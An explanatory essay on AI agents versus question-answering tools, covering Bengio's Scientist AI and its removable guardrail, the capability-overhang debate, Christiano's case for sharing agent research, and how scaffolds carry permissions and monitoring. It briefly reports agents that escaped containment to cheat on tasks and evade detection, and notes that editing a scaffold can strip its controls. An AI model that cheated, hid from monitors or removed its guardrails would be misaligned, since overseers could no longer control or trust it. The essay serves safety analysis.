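If human review takes half the time a task needs, a faster machine can at most double the overall speed. A trading firm that keeps a human reviewer will therefore lose to one that doesn't. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess contests between teams of people and programs, human players at first improved on the program's choices, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

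Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. An agent can always refrain from acting, so it should do at least as well as a tool. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The economic argument has held up better. Companies now spend heavily on training agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that their customers want them. The argument about intelligence is harder to reconcile with how language models developed. They got most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing any of it, and developers added large-scale practice at acting only later.

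A tool could also recommend using an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of a tool that has to find the best plan for a goal using whatever its owner has available. The owner's most effective resource may be the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

### Scientist AI and the scaffold around it

The most developed proposal for a system that only answers questions is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an AI system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, the means to act in the world, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, restricts the system's actions to reporting probabilities, and aims to remove its goals.

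The system has one part that proposes theories to explain its data and another that uses these theories to answer questions. For a question $X$, a possible answer $Y$ and data $D$, it estimates

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(Y \mid X, \tau)\,P(\tau \mid D)$$

where $\tau$ runs over the theories. Suppose it is 90 percent likely that the web-shop test fails because the code never subtracts the discount, and 10 percent likely that the test itself is wrong. If a certain edit would make the test pass 95 percent of the time under the first theory and never under the second, the system should report a probability of 85.5 percent. It has no reason to prefer that the test passes.

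A short program can turn this system into an agent. A language model generates twenty commands, and the program queries the predictor on how likely each one is to lead to a passing test, runs the best one, and adds the result to the next query. A four-step repair would take 80 queries. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* itself describes this kind of conversion and warns that a user could do it by accident. It proposes guarding against this with a second copy of the system that blocks risky queries and answers, security around the system, and laws.

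The later work makes a narrower claim. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes harm through hidden goals of its own. The training data distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so that the system treats people's stated goals as evidence about those people and doesn't adopt them. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after somebody uses its predictions. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most

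$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues define $R_{\text{shell}}$ by grouping untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, then taking the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share. The bound is the product of the two, so if $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, it would be one in a million. They give reasons to expect a small product, but they have no measured values for a real system.

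They explicitly leave out misuse and the safety of agents built on the predictor. In their design, any agency comes from scaffold code that people can inspect. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by a set amount. For example, an answer that raises the probability of harm from 1 to 2 percent raises the log-odds by about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. Whoever runs the scaffold can delete this check.

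In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that the world is demanding agents and that his next step is to build one from the predictor. The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He acknowledged that someone could remove this guardrail.

Critics doubt that predictors and agents are distinct enough for this. Raymond D argues that once a predictor's outputs consistently affect the world, it is easy to make some kind of agent by accident, even without feedback. According to *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" could include building an agent to do it. A guardrail might catch that answer, but only if the predictor identified the danger.

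A scaffold that is easy to build therefore undermines the claim that a system is safe because it only answers questions. Such a system could still be less likely to have goals that nobody gave it, which would be an advantage over a model trained by rewarding results. The company could keep the guardrail in place if it hosted the model itself, but if it released the weights, the design would offer little protection against deliberate misuse.

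The design is also far from ready for use in a leading model. LawZero, the organization that Bengio founded to develop it, had raised about $35 million by the time of Wiblin's interview, but a full-scale version would cost billions. The design could be used sooner to supervise existing agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and independent checks provide further protection.

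### The dispute over overhang

The more latent ability a model still has, the sooner a developer's judgment of it can become outdated. In 2025, AI safety researchers argued online about how much latent ability models have. The researcher who started the discussion had studied open-source models and believed that companies were creating a large overhang of latent ability by moving to the next model before they understood the current one. People discovered most of what GPT-3 could do only after its release. If current models are similar, a rule that takes effect when tests find a dangerous ability may take effect too late.

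One critic thought the overhang had shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out most of the easily reached ability. The critic suggested treating a model's results on the kinds of tasks it trained on as a rough upper limit on its performance in messier work. Using far more compute on each task might give today's models the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but it would be too expensive to be practical.

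Another critic noted that work on scaffolds brought only small gains. Claude Opus 4 solved 67 percent of SWE-bench tasks with little more than a command line, compared with 74 percent in a better set-up. METR's improvements to its GPT-4 scaffold had added much less than OpenAI's post-training, so waiting six months for the next model worked better than building a better scaffold for the old one. But the critic granted that reasoning models had revealed a real post-training overhang, and that nobody knew how much remained.

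A third researcher suggested testing whether maximum elicitation could bring the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier up to the current level. The first researcher replied, in effect, that failing to think of examples proves little, because in three years people will know much more about using today's models. That is probably true, but it makes the claim very hard to refute.

The experiment with 29 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions comes close to the proposed test, because the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model it improved was available to download about four months before DeepSeek released R1. Finding the training method had been expensive, but applying the result to an existing model cost almost nothing. So both sides can be partly right. Improving the scaffold around a well-tuned coding model may help only a little for years, and then one new training method may bring out a lot of ability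 at once, including in open-weight models that nobody can withdraw.

Elicitation may also bring larger gains outside programming. The critics accepted that companies had put much less effort into tasks such as running a small business or using a graphical browser. One critic thought more elicitation could plausibly make models much more helpful for building biological weapons, which would make open-weight models more dangerous than they seem. Companies have little reason to train models to help with this, so coding results are weak evidence of how much elicitation would add.

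### Whether to improve agents openly

People who test models for dangerous abilities learn how to build better agents, and they have to decide how much of this to publish. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, who founded the organization where METR began, argued for sharing a lot, including test results, descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses, and even small design improvements that are hard to separate from the results.

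He argues partly that agents made from language models are unusually safe for their level of ability. They work in steps that people can read, and a good scaffold gets the same result from a weaker model, which is less likely to be deceptive. He also thinks neglecting agents creates "dry tinder", because a sudden rise in investment could then bring very fast progress.

Christiano guesses that speeding up AI progress by one day now through better agents would slow it by half a day later, once the easy improvements had run out. If a day of preparation later is worth $v$ days now, the net benefit is

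$$0.5v - 1$$

which is positive only if $v$ is above 2. He puts $v$ at about 2 for technical safety research and higher for policy, since governments respond to what AI can already do. But he would accept anything from 0 to 0.9 in place of 0.5, and at 0.2 a later day would have to be worth five. He is ambivalent about the overall effect, and he strongly discourages people from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety.

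He is much more confident that it is good to share what models can do. Developers take too few precautions when they underestimate their models, and governments may not act at all. His "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing this information are 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress.

One objection at the time was that companies would soon stop building agents from readable steps, because training them on whole tasks would work better. This has largely happened. Christiano's claim about safety applied to agents made from separate, readable parts, so we can infer little from it about most of today's leading agents. He had also written that agents might reach human-level usefulness before serious reward hacking appeared. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, Bengio describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and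 tried to avoid detection.

Others objected that publishing an improvement is easy to defend only if somebody else would soon have found it, and that knowing about a dangerous ability helps only if people have a workable plan for responding. Neither objection is decisive against publishing test results, because people are unlikely to make such a plan for a danger they don't know about. Christiano's estimate also leaves out a benefit for safety research. Redwood Research points out that people who want a model to do this research also face the problem of getting its full performance.

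*LLMs as a planning overhang* considers a more radical policy of speeding up agents and slowing down language models that can plan but don't act. The reasoning is that people will build agents anyway, so it is better if they do so before language models have a large stock of planning ability for those agents to use. This is almost the opposite of Bengio's strategy, and the case for it depends on that unused ability, the overhang, being large and easy to turn into agents.

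There is a case for publishing test results whether or not agents are safe. Publishing another general-purpose coding scaffold probably does little good or harm now that good ones are free. Training tasks with automatic checks, or successful trajectories from a strong model, are more sensitive because training on them can make many other models more capable.

### Who gains, and what needs protection

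Free scaffolds help weaker developers most when their models make careless mistakes, and less when the models can't find the bug. Companies that train a model and its scaffold together have a further advantage on some tasks. Cursor got some of this advantage without pretraining a model, but it needed an open-weight model to start from and a great deal of computing power. Methods that generate many attempts for each answer also favour whoever can pay for them.

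Catching up with the leading companies matters less for misuse than for business. Someone with last year's open-weight model and a free scaffold has roughly last year's agent. If that agent is dangerous enough, the fact that leading companies have better ones doesn't protect anyone from it.

Scaffolds mostly don't need the protection that parameters do. A leading model's parameters are very expensive to produce but can fit on a few drives, so stealing them would save a thief nearly the whole cost of training. Copying a hundred-line scaffold would save perhaps a day's work, and OpenAI and Google already publish the code of Codex and Gemini CLI. Because scaffolds are so easy to get, stolen parameters are more dangerous than the model's behaviour in a chat window suggests.

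Some scaffolds are exceptions. A scaffold containing tested procedures for attacking power stations would save a thief the hardest part of the work, and so would a collection of successful attack trajectories. Safety testers may produce both. In 2023, Christiano's colleagues published a description of their tests on GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of their agents, although Christiano thought they should eventually share much more.

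Companies also have to protect scaffolds against tampering, even when the code is public. An agent's permissions, spending limits and monitoring often depend on the scaffold, as the guardrail does in Bengio's design. Someone who can edit the scaffold on a company's servers could remove these controls without changing the model's parameters.

<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the participants in the 2025 overhang discussion appear by position only, because those pages were marked as background and not to be named. The June 2020 command-line example also comes from a background page. The release dates of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the public status of the Codex and Gemini CLI code, and the roles given for Barnes, Christiano and Clark come from background knowledge; check them before printing. -->
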